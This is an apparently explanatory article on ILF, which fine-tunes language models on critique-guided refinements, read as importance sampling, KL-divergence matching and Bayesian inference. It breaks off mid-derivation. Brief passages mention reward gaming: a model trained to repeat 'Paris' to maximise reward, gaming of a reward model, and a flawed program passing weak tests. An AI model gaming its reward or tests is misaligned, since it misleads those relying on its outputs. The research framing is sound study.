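# Fine-tuning on critique-guided refinements, read as approximate inference and reward-weighted imitation

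## What is refine-then-imitate training?

Refine-then-imitate training uses written criticism to improve a language model. The model answers a prompt, a person writes what is wrong with the answer, and a model rewrites the answer using that criticism. Engineers then fine-tune the original model to produce the rewritten answer directly from the prompt. The best-known version is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which two companion papers introduced in March 2023 together with a mathematical account of what the training does.

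The method sits between two older ways of teaching a language model what people want. In one, people write good answers and the model learns to copy them, which takes skilled labour for every example. In the other, people only mark which of two answers is better. This is quick, but each mark conveys little, as Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A preference for one summary over another does not show whether the rejected summary had a wrong fact or a clumsy sentence. A written critique explains what was wrong, and its writer does not have to produce the corrected answer. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) expect that describing a bug will often be less work than fixing it, since a fix may also involve restructuring the program, reading documentation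 and testing.

### One repair, step by step

The paper on code prints a small example. The task is to write a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The task description includes one sample case: for the numbers 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 7, the result should be 37. The flawed attempt reads:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
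```

The function sorts the list and adds the first three entries. On the sample case it correctly returns 7 + 10 + 20 = 37. But it doesn't check that the entries are positive, as the task requires, so for the list −5, 1, 2, 3 it would return −2 instead of 6.

In the critique, a human points out the missing condition and explains that the function should leave out zero and negative numbers. A model then receives the task, the flawed function and the critique, and writes a revised answer, called a refinement. The refinement keeps the original code and adds one line at the top, `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]`, to remove those numbers.

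The task description and the repaired function now form a training example, with the description as input and the function as output. The example includes neither the flawed attempt nor the critique.

### The loop

In what follows, x is the prompt, y0 is the first attempt, f is the critique and y is a refinement. The policy, π, is the model being trained, and the refiner is the model that writes refinements. One round of ILF, in the general form that Scheurer and colleagues give, runs as follows.

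1. For a prompt x, sample a first attempt y0 from the policy.
2. Ask a person to read x and y0 and write a critique f.
3. Give x, y0 and f to the refiner and sample N refinements.
4. Score the refinements with a judge and keep the best one, y.
5. Store the pair (x, y). Discard y0 and f.
6. When every prompt has its pair, fine-tune the policy to produce y from x.

The next round starts again at step 1 with the fine-tuned policy and fresh prompts. The two 2023 papers fill these roles quite differently.

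| Role | Summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | Programs (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a Reddit post | Write a short Python function |
| Source of y0 | FeedME, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions | CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, on tasks where none of 30 attempts worked |
| Critique | The single most important shortcoming | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Refiner | FeedME, with a longer prompt | A second copy of CodeGen-Mono, fine-tuned on human repairs for 44 tasks |
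| Refinements per attempt | 5 | 30 |
| Judge | FeedME, asked whether the refinement incorporates the critique | Unit tests, which run the program on known cases |
| Model fine-tuned at the end | GPT-3 175B | CodeGen-Mono 6.1B |

Neither column's experiments follow the six steps exactly. In the summary experiments, one model wrote the first attempts and another learned from the refinements, because OpenAI's service did not let customers fine-tune FeedME. In the code experiments, the judge could not pick a best refinement, since every program that passes all the tests scores the same, so the experimenters chose one passing program per task at random. The main results in both papers come from a single round, although the algorithm allows for many.

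The three core steps (refine, select, fine-tune) are a little older than the name. In a 2022 workshop paper, Scheurer and others used them to train a summariser on 100 critiques they had written themselves. They selected the refinement that scored as most similar in meaning to the critique. That rule stopped working on the more varied critiques of hired annotators, and the 2023 paper replaced it with the prompted judge in the table. The 2023 papers also added the mathematical account and the application to code. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues later merged the two 2023 papers into one journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024). Others had taken up the pattern in the meantime. Scheurer and colleagues point to a dialogue assistant that Bai and others trained in 2022 on critiques written by a language model rather than a person.

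### What the training example leaves out

Step 5 matters because the policy must learn to give, from x alone, the same answer that the refiner produced from x, y0 and f. In the Python case, the refiner only has to turn an explicit instruction about zero and negative numbers into a line of code, while the policy has to notice the word "positive" on its own.

The omission is practical, because people who use the finished model want a good answer the first time and nobody is there to criticise a draft. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) define their problem this way in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Critiques are available during training but not in use, so the revised answer has to update how the policy responds to the original prompt without the critique. They found that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the whole exchange mostly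 improved the second answer and did little for the first.

The refiner and the policy can be the same network. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), for example, the same weights generate both the draft and the refined answer, and only the prompt differs. Training then teaches the model to do without a critique what it can already do with one.

Some later methods keep the critique. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a policy that takes the feedback as input, aiming to generate the kind of answers that attract praise. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call the choice between keeping and dropping the critique a central question. Keeping it preserves more information, but they warn that a model trained this way may learn to follow critiques even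 when the critiques are wrong.

Dropping the critique can remove information the policy needs to produce the refined answer. In the Python example, the task description contains the word "positive", so the prompt holds everything the policy needs. Suppose instead that the critic had asked for the result to be rounded to two decimals, for a reason the description never mentions. Nobody could then work out the stored answer from the prompt. Such a detail is privileged information, which means it is available when the training answer is written but not when the trained model is used. Fine-tuning treats pairs with and without privileged information the same way.

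### Policies, rewards and temperature

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks one. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer:

π(y|x) = π(first token | x) × π(second token | x, first token) × …

A policy is a probability distribution over answers. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model supplies only this distribution, and that choosing an answer from it is a separate step. In the Python task, the policy before training assigns some probability to the flawed function, the repaired one, and countless other programs, and training shifts probability among them.

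Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over the stored pairs. If the policy gives a stored answer a probability of 0.01, the loss for that pair is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.3, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. When one prompt occurs with several different answers, the average loss is lowest if the policy reproduces their frequencies. For example, if answer A appears in 80% of the pairs and answer B in 20%, the policy with the lowest loss gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, even if A is much better. The quality of an answer therefore affects fine-tuning only through the choice of which answers go into the data, and how often.

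A reward R(x, y) is a number that measures how good answer y is for prompt x. Chen and colleagues use 1 for a program that passes all its unit tests and 0 for any other. Scheurer and colleagues ask a language model a yes-or-no question about the refinement. Their reward is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". They average this over five wordings of the question, because the answer depends on the phrasing. Both rewards are proxies for what people want, and either can be wrong.

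To turn rewards into a distribution, the 2023 papers give each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, exp(R/τ). The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour high rewards. Suppose two programs start out equally probable, and one has reward 1 and the other reward 0. The better program's probability becomes 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.25, and it approaches 1 as τ approaches 0. The papers write β for 1/τ, so their "β goes to infinity" means that τ goes to 0. This temperature is different from the token temperature used in text generation, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities of the next token. Scheurer and colleagues generated their test summaries at a token temperature of 1.0 while taking τ in their formula to 0.

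### Two directions of mismatch

The mathematical account of ILF describes training as bringing the policy close to a target distribution that favours high-reward answers. This requires a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

summed over all answers y. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and its value generally changes if p and q trade places. With the target held fixed and the policy under adjustment, KL(target‖policy) is the forward divergence and KL(policy‖target) the reverse, a convention that *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) sets out.

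Two made-up cases, each with two possible answers, A and B, show the difference. In the first, A and B are equally good programs, but the policy almost never writes B. In the second, A is the repaired function and B is the flawed one, and the policy writes each half the time.

| Case | Target (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy misses a good answer | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
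| Policy adds a bad answer | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The forward divergence is large when the policy misses something the target contains, and the reverse divergence is large when the policy adds something the target lacks. If the policy's probability for B in the first case shrank to zero, the forward divergence would grow without limit, while the reverse would level off at about 0.69. The asymmetry comes from how each divergence averages errors. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on aligning another class of generative model, explains that the forward direction weights errors by the target's probabilities and the reverse by the current model's, so answers the model rarely produces hardly count in the reverse.

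The choice between forward and reverse divergence matters because real policies don't match the target exactly. If they did, both divergences would be zero. A policy that minimises the forward divergence tends to spread its probability over everything in the target, while one that minimises the reverse divergence often concentrates on part of it.

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the forward divergence, provided that the stored answers are samples from the target. This is because the cross-entropy loss equals the forward divergence plus a term that depends only on the data, as Aboulalaâ derives for training in general and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) notes for fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. A model can have a low forward divergence and still put some probability on implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model that puts 3% of its probability on such tokens at each step,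 which makes it almost certain to draw at least one over 500 tokens.

### Why a formal account is useful

An engineer can run the loop without any of this mathematics, by collecting corrected answers and training on them. But the recipe does not specify whether the finished policy should write one best program per task or spread its probability over all the programs that work. Scheurer and colleagues want a variety of good answers and present this as a difference from reinforcement learning, yet their procedure keeps only one refinement per prompt. This tension is easier to see when the target is written as a formula with a temperature.

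Writing down the aim also shows where the procedure is approximate. It produces the stored answers through attempt, critique and refinement instead of sampling them from the target distribution, and correcting exactly for that difference would require probabilities that the procedure never computes.

The most practical use of a theoretical account is predicting when the training will fail. Tayal and colleagues observe that learning from verbal feedback still lacks formal guarantees, and that it remains unclear when such feedback improves a policy. If the judge in the Python example had only the sample case from the task description, an unrepaired copy of the flawed function would pass, because it returns the expected 37 on that case. Fine-tuning would then teach the bug as readily as the repair. An account that specifies what the judge, the refiner and the prompt must each contribute lets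 an experimenter check those requirements before paying for critiques. In the code study, each critique and its hand-written repair together cost about $23 and took 27 minutes.

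## How does matching a better distribution become ordinary fine-tuning?

Scheurer and colleagues' derivation of ILF starts from a target distribution that nobody can sample from and ends with the cross-entropy loss on one refinement per prompt. Some steps are exact and others are approximations. The most consequential approximation drops the refiner's probabilities from the calculation, which changes the distribution the policy learns.

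One invented example illustrates all the steps. A prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 2. The chain of attempt, critique and refinement produces these answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.05.

### The target

For a prompt x, the target gives answer y the probability

target(y|x) = exp(R(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(R(x, y)/τ) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example at τ = 1, the target is about 0.05 for A, 0.15 for B, and 0.40 each for C and D. The 2023 papers describe it as proportional to quality. Strictly, it is proportional to the exponential of the reward, so at τ = 1 each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by 2.7.

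The formula is older than ILF. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, used it to train speech recognisers and translation systems, with a reward for closeness to a reference transcript or translation. They assume a finite set of outputs, such as sentences up to some maximum length. Chen and colleagues define their policy over all finite sequences of tokens, of which there are infinitely many. Even a sequence with reward 0 has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so Z(x) would be infinite over that set, and the target exists only if something caps the length.

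Even with a cap on length, the target distribution contains a great deal of nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^225 strings of 48 tokens, the limit for summaries in Scheurer and colleagues' tests, and hardly any of them are English. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then at τ = 1 the best summary has at most 2.7 times the weight of a random string, so the random strings hold nearly all of the probability because there are so many of them. If 10^25 of the strings were good summaries with reward 1 and the rest had reward 0, the temperature would have to fall to about 0.002 before the good ones held half of the probability.

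Most uses of the formula avoid this by multiplying exp(R/τ) by a reference distribution, usually the model before training. Strings that the reference model would almost never write then stay improbable whatever their reward. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on training models over several turns, derives this version as the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The target in the main text of the 2023 papers has no reference distribution, so only the reward separates a fluent summary from gibberish.

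### From divergence to cross-entropy

The aim is to bring the policy π close to the target in forward KL divergence, averaged over prompts. Writing out the logarithm of the ratio splits the divergence into two sums over answers:

KL(target‖π) = Σ target(y|x) log target(y|x) − Σ target(y|x) log π(y|x).

The first sum doesn't involve the policy, so fine-tuning can't change it. What remains is to minimise the cross-entropy,

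−Σ target(y|x) log π(y|x).

This step is exact and gives supervised learning in which every possible answer is a training example, weighted by its target probability. For the four answers, the loss at τ = 1 is 0.05 × −log π(A) + 0.15 × −log π(B) + 0.40 × −log π(C) + 0.40 × −log π(D). It is lowest when the policy gives the answers those same four probabilities.

Norouzi and colleagues also work out the opposite direction, minimising KL(π‖target) for the same target. This amounts to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. They preferred the forward direction because its training samples come from a fixed distribution, whereas reinforcement learning has to keep sampling from a model that changes as it learns.

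With real text, nobody can compute Z(x) or the sum, which runs over all 10^225 strings. A few samples from the target would give a usable estimate of the sum. Norouzi and colleagues could draw such samples because their reward was the negative edit distance to a known correct sentence, where edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace. They counted roughly how many strings lie at each distance (about (2m + 1)v at distance one, for a sentence of m tokens and a vocabulary of v), chose a distance at random in the right proportions, and then chose a string at that distance. This method doesn't carry over to the quality of a Reddit summary, because there is no similar way to count the strings at each level of quality.

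### Critique and refinement as a way of sampling

Importance sampling gets round the problem by drawing from a different distribution q, the proposal, and correcting each draw with a weight:

−Σ target(y|x) log π(y|x) = −Σ q(y|x) × [target(y|x) / q(y|x)] × log π(y|x).

The two q's cancel, so this too is exact, as long as q gives some probability to every answer that has probability under the target. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) states this condition. In the example at τ = 1, the importance weights for A, B, C and D are about 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 8.0. D's weight is 13 times C's because the chain produces D only a thirteenth as often.

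This is where written feedback enters the mathematics. Any q that meets the condition gives the right answer eventually, but a poor one gives wildly varying weights, and the estimate then hangs on a few lucky draws. Scheurer and colleagues therefore want a proposal close to the target. They have no formula for what people want, but a critic's remarks carry information about it. Their proposal is the output of the whole chain:

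q(y|x) = Σ refiner(y|x, y0, f) × p(f|x, y0) × π(y0|x),

where the sum runs over all first attempts y0 and all critiques f. The probability of a refinement y adds up every route by which the chain could have arrived at it. If the chain matched the target exactly, all the weights would equal 1 and, as Khalifa and colleagues note for their own method, the procedure would be standard supervised training.

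### Dropping the denominator

Computing the weight target/q requires the value of q(y|x). Sampling from the chain is easy, but evaluating q(y|x) would mean summing over every attempt and every critique, and the middle factor, p(f|x, y0), describes a human annotator's behaviour, which we can't compute. Khalifa and colleagues could keep the weights because their proposal was a language model, which gives a probability for any string.

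Scheurer and colleagues deal with the problem by assuming that q is constant across the sampled refinements. They argue that human feedback is so good that the samples are all equally good. The code paper introduces the weights but doesn't explain how to divide by q. When Chen and colleagues submitted the merged paper to a journal, a reviewer objected that the method never uses the importance-sampling equation, since the density of a multi-stage process is intractable. They replied, in *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, that they had deleted the explanation by mistake, and they restored the equal-quality assumption. The journal version assumes only that q is "relatively constant".

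The reason does not support the assumption, because it concerns how good the refinements are, while the assumption concerns how probable they are. C and D are equally good, but one is 13 times as likely as the other. If all the refinements were equally good, there would be no point in having a judge choose among them, and in the experiments they were not. In the code experiments, a single refinement passed the tests 19% of the time. In the summary experiments, crowd workers found that a randomly chosen refinement dealt with the critique's main point in about half of cases.

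Importance weights can also be computed without the intractable q. Given a recorded attempt and critique, the refinements come from refiner(y|x, y0, f), an ordinary language model whose probabilities can be computed directly. Dividing the target by this probability gives a valid weight without a sum over critiques, but training on these weights would work badly. Suppose the log-probabilities of two refinements differ by 10, which is common for texts of 30 tokens or more. If their rewards were equal, the less likely refinement would receive about 22,000 times the weight. With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 1, a difference in reward could offset that by a factor of 2.7 at most. Training would therefore favour the refinements that were least likely under the refiner. This happens because the target has no reference distribution, so it gives a garbled string and a fluent one the same probability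 if their rewards are equal.

So leaving out q is a more sensible choice than its stated justification suggests. (A later method, iw-SFT, puts importance weights back into fine-tuning but clips them to keep them from running away, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes.)

### From weights to a single winner

With q gone, the weight of a refinement is exp(R/τ)/Z(x). The constant Z(x) is still unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Dividing each weight by the total over the N refinements makes it cancel:

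w_i = exp(R_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(R_j/τ).

This is self-normalisation. Suppose the chain's five refinements are A, B and three copies of C. At τ = 1, A gets a weight of 0.04, B gets 0.11, and the three copies of C share 0.86. At τ = 0.25, the copies of C share 0.99. Self-normalised estimates approach the right value as the number of samples grows, but five summaries per prompt is a small sample. Each estimate is also a ratio of two estimates, and its bias at a finite sample size has no simple expression, according to lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2016).

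The reward also changes here. The target uses R(x, y), the quality of an answer to a prompt. Scheurer and colleagues replace it with a score that also depends on the attempt and the critique, arguing that quality does not depend on these but is easier to assess with them in view. However, they ask the judge whether the new text incorporates the feedback. A summary can do that and still contain an error the critic did not mention, and the same summary can score high after one critique and low after another.

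Finally, they let τ go to 0. The refinement with the highest score then takes all the weight, and the loss for a prompt becomes

−log π(y_best|x),

which is ordinary fine-tuning on the best-scored refinement. The 2023 summary paper prints this last formula without its minus sign, so that minimising it as written would make the best refinement less likely. The journal version has the sign. It also presents the limit as a result of sampling at low temperatures, but that is the token temperature, which for the refiner in the code experiments was 0.8, and not τ.

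### The distribution that training really fits

Each answer turns up among the refinements with frequency q(y|x) and, when it does, counts in proportion to exp(R/τ). Proper importance weights would have divided the frequency out again. Without that division, an answer's total weight in the training data is proportional to the product of the two, and the policy learns the effective target

effective(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/τ) / Z′(x),

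with a new constant Z′(x) to make the probabilities add up to 1.

| Answer | Reward | Chain q | Named target, τ = 1 | Effective target, τ = 1 | Named target, τ near 0 | Effective target, τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| D | 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

D is as good as C but gets much less probability. At τ = 1 it also gets less than B, a worse answer that the chain produces four times as often as D. Lowering the temperature drives the probabilities of A and B toward zero but leaves the ratio of D to C unchanged, because C and D have the same reward. When there is a single best answer, the named and effective targets agree in the low-temperature limit, since both put all their probability on it.

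The product form, a sampling distribution times an exponentiated score, is common. Scheurer and colleagues derive it in an appendix, using the same kind of variational argument as *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026). *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) describes an older method, advantage-weighted regression, as minimising the forward KL divergence from a target of the same form. In the main text of the ILF papers, though, the formula for the target omits q, so a reader who stops there would expect C and D to be equal.

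*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the gap between a small batch of refinements and the effective target. The bound applies to a procedure that draws N samples and then picks one at random with the probabilities w_i above, which on average is the same as weighting all N. As N grows, the distribution of the pick converges to the effective target, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 with five samples if τ is at least 0.91, and with 30 samples if τ is at least 0.39. As τ goes to 0, the procedure becomes best-of-N sampling and the bound no longer limits the divergence. For a fixed N, best-of-N can stay far from the ideal. In the paper's example with three possible answers, where the best answer has a probability of 0.05, best-of-N needs around 50 samples to get close.

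The refiner therefore limits the result, however good the judge is. The same paper cites proofs that best-of-N output differs from the distribution it samples by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is 0.81 for the five refinements in the summary experiments and 2.4 for the 30 in the code experiments. Even perfect weights cannot restore an answer that isn't in the batch, and in the four-answer example, five draws contain no D 77% of the time.

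The algorithm also samples differently from the formula. The derivation uses N samples from q, which would require N separate attempts, each with its own critique. The algorithm draws all N refinements from one attempt and one critique, since critiques are the expensive part. Suppose that half of all critiques lead the refiner to answers with reward 2, and the other half lead only to answers with reward 0. At a low temperature, the effective target gives answers from the second group almost no probability. But the algorithm compares refinements only with others from the same critique, so for about half of the prompts it stores an answer with reward 0. The policy therefore fits an average of many effective targets, one for each pair of attempt and critique, in which an unhelpful critique counts as much as a helpful one.

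### When the judge is a test suite

The version for programs puts the judge inside the proposal. With fail(y0) equal to 1 if the attempt fails its unit tests and 0 otherwise, and pass(y) defined in the same way for passing, Chen and colleagues use

q(y|x) ∝ Σ π(y0|x) × fail(y0) × p(f|x, y0) × refiner(y|x, y0, f) × pass(y).

One filter lets only failed first attempts into the chain, and a second keeps only the refinements that work. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues generalise both filters to any reward with a threshold. They omit the filters for summaries because they assume every first attempt can be improved.

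Because the reward in the code experiments is 1 or 0, the named target at τ near 0 is uniform over all working programs, so a clumsy solution that nobody would write is as probable as the obvious one. The effective target is the refiner's own distribution with the failures removed. The code experiments pick one of the passing refinements at random, which is a fair draw from that distribution for the given attempt and critique. The summary experiments follow the effective target less faithfully in this respect, because they choose the highest-scoring refinement and so don't preserve the refiner's proportions.

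*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a general form of this result. Fine-tuning on samples with positive reward, each weighted by its reward, minimises the cross-entropy to a target distribution proportional to the sampling distribution times the reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, the target needs no exponential or temperature.

At any temperature above 0, the named target gives failing programs some probability and the filtered chain gives them none, so the condition that Khalifa and colleagues state for importance sampling does not hold. It can hold only as the temperature approaches 0, and then only if the chain can produce every working program. The second filter also changes the mix of prompts. The refiner produced at least one working program for 61% of its 128 tasks, which gave 78 training examples, and the other 50 tasks dropped out. The loss therefore averages over only the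 tasks that the refiner could repair, instead of all tasks as intended.

The experimenters had annotators choose the first attempts by picking, from the incorrect programs for a task, one that looked relatively easy to correct. This probably raised the number of successful repairs. It also means that the factor π(y0|x) × fail(y0) doesn't accurately describe how the first attempts were selected, since it leaves out the annotators' judgment of what was fixable.

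### Where would diversity come from?

The target distribution supports Scheurer and colleagues' claim that ILF yields a diverse set of good answers when the temperature τ is moderate. When τ is near 0, it supports the claim only if several answers tie for the highest reward. But the procedure keeps only one answer per prompt, so the loss for that prompt is lowest when the policy gives the stored answer a probability of 1.

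Some diversity can survive because a policy learns from many prompts at once. If 100 tasks resembled the four-answer example, the stored data would contain about 93 answers like C and 7 like D, and a policy that generalized across tasks would pick up roughly those proportions. In this sense, the effective target describes the outcome of training, even though no prompt has more than one stored answer. But the variety comes from the chain, so approaches the refiner seldom takes stay rare. The journal version makes the more careful claim that the training data allow the model to learn to generate diverse outputs with high average reward.

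The argument about the direction of the divergence has better support than the argument about ILF itself. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) starts from a target much like the effective target for programs, a pre-trained model with the incorrect answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones kept. It argues that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimises the reverse divergence to such a target. The paper's training method can be set anywhere between the forward and reverse directions. On theorem proving in the Lean proof language, it outperformed earlier methods on coverage, a measure of how many different problems a model can solve given repeated tries. This supports using forward KL with a target that still has some spread, whereas ILF uses forward KL but removes the spread.

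Norouzi and colleagues' results also suggest that τ near 0 is not the best setting. Their models did best at temperatures high enough that training rarely included the reference sentence itself. Their reward and task were different, so the finding may not carry over to refinements. One could test this without additional critiques by keeping some of the refinements that the experimenters discarded and weighting them at a moderate temperature.

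| Approximation | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use N refinements in place of a sum over all answers | A loss that a computer can evaluate | Good answers that the refiner rarely writes are often missing from the batch |
| Take all N from one attempt and one critique | One critique per prompt is enough | The best refinement of a hopeless critique still enters the data, unless a filter removes it |
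| Treat q as constant | Nobody has to evaluate the chain, and fluent text keeps its advantage | The target changes from exp(R/τ) to q·exp(R/τ), so D loses to C |
| Self-normalise the weights | The unknown constant Z cancels | A bias of unknown size when N is small |
| Let the judge see the attempt and the critique | An easier question for the judge | The score measures obedience to the critique, which is only part of quality |
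| Take τ to 0 | Standard fine-tuning on one answer per prompt | No spread within a prompt, against the stated aim of diverse good answers |
| Keep only failed attempts and passing programs | Every training example passes its tests | Tasks that the refiner cannot repair disappear from the average |

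## Is it Bayesian inference, and what plays the part of the prior?

The effective target, q(y|x) exp(R/τ), has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before some evidence arrives, by a likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis accounts for the evidence. Rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior. In an appendix, Scheurer and colleagues also derive ILF as Bayesian inference and present it as a counterpart to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

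The formula has the form of Bayesian inference, but its prior is the chain of attempt, critique and refinement rather than the pretrained model one would expect. The second derivation also lacks the guarantee of improvement that usually comes with this kind of argument.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start with training that only maximises reward. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or on a handful if several tie. They call this distribution collapse, and they point out that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on the paper, gives an example from earlier work in which a model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word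 "Paris". Many ordinary sentences qualify, and repeating the word does not increase the reward, but the trained model wrote "Paris" as often as it could.

In practice, engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model π0, so that training maximises

(average reward under π) − τ KL(π‖π0).

The policy that scores highest on this objective is

posterior(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

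with Z(x) again making the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly τ KL(π‖posterior). Reinforcement learning with the penalty is therefore the same problem as minimising a reverse KL divergence to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference: they approximate a distribution they can't sample from by the closest one in a family they can handle.

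The four answers from before have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 2. If the pretrained model gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the posterior at τ = 1 is about 0.18, 0.29, 0.40 and 0.13. The pretrained model has no penalty, so its score on the objective is its average reward, 0.70. A policy that always writes C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.90, so it scores 0.10. The posterior has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, so it scores 1.03, the highest of any policy.

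The factor exp(R/τ) is sometimes literally a likelihood. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at τ = 1 the posterior is the pretrained model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For other rewards, Korbak and colleagues treat the exponential as the standard way to turn a score into a distribution, and they mention alternatives, such as multiplying π0 by 1 for texts that meet an all-or-nothing requirement and by 0 for the rest.

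ILF's reward for summaries is one case where the Bayesian reading isn't literal. The reward is already the probability that the judge answers "yes", so Bayes' rule would multiply the prior by the reward itself. Suppose the judge gives one refinement a 0.9 chance of "yes" and another 0.3. The literal weights differ by a factor of 3. The exponential weights differ by a factor of 1.8 at τ = 1, and that factor grows without limit as τ approaches 0. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. In the limit as τ approaches 0, which ILF uses, the judge's reward overrides any difference in prior probability among the candidates.

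### A target without a prior

ILF's stated target leaves out π0, which amounts to assuming a uniform prior over all strings. Korbak (2024) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that in reinforcement learning a uniform prior turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and removes the pretrained model's knowledge of language from the objective.

The three candidates for the prior lead to quite different targets at τ = 1.

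| What multiplies exp(R/τ) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a uniform prior (ILF's named target) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The pretrained model (Korbak and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| The refinement chain (ILF's effective target) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The pretrained model writes C three times as often as D, and the posterior that uses it as the prior keeps that ratio, just as the effective target keeps the chain's ratio of C to D. But the chain isn't a prior in the ordinary sense of a belief held before the evidence, because a person's critique has already shaped it. The pretrained model affects the chain only indirectly, through the first attempts and whatever the refiner inherited from its own pretraining.

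Nothing in ILF's loss limits how far fine-tuning can move the policy. Scheurer and colleagues found that training on refinements moved it further, as measured by KL divergence in both directions, than training on human-written summaries did. This surprised them, because they had expected refinements to be closer to what the model already wrote.

One way to restore the missing prior is to add it to the loss. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) sample a batch of answers, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune on them with an extra term proportional to KL(π0‖π). They say one could read this as a "heuristic Bayesian update". It is only heuristic because it doesn't compute a posterior. For a fixed set of selected answers, the policy that minimises the two forward divergences together is a weighted average of the selected answers and the pretrained model, whereas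 a posterior is a product. Suppose selection keeps only C and D, in the ratio of three to one, and the two terms have equal weight. The average still gives A a probability of 0.25, half of what it had before, while a product would give it zero. The extra term does protect against collapse, and Mukobi and colleagues report that it lowered reward somewhat but greatly reduced gaming of the reward model.

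ILF minimises the forward KL divergence rather than the reverse, which is compatible with the Bayesian reading. Korbak and colleagues discuss a method by Khalifa and others that fits the same kind of target in the forward direction, with comparable results. They use it to argue that penalised reinforcement learning works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. In his thesis, Korbak lists ILF among the methods that condition a model on human preferences, with a target defined by a procedure involving several language models and people. He separates this from the stronger "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", that policies trained in practice are best understood as conditional models. The mathematics concerns the optimum of the objective, so it can't establish how a partly trained network behaves.

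### The second derivation

Scheurer and colleagues' appendix begins with a yes-or-no variable, "good", which is true when an answer is of high quality by human standards. Its probability grows exponentially with the reward. (They write the temperature as β here, having used β for its inverse in the main text.) To make this a proper probability, one can subtract the highest possible reward:

p(good|x, y) = exp((R(x, y) − R_max)/τ).

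In the four-answer example at τ = 1, this is exp(R − 2), which gives 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B, and 1 for both C and D. Training should maximise the logarithm of the policy's overall success probability,

log p(good|x) = log Σ π(y|x) p(good|x, y).

The pretrained policy's success probability is 0.38.

Now take any distribution q over answers. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

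log p(good|x) ≥ Σ q(y|x) log [π(y|x) p(good|x, y) / q(y|x)].

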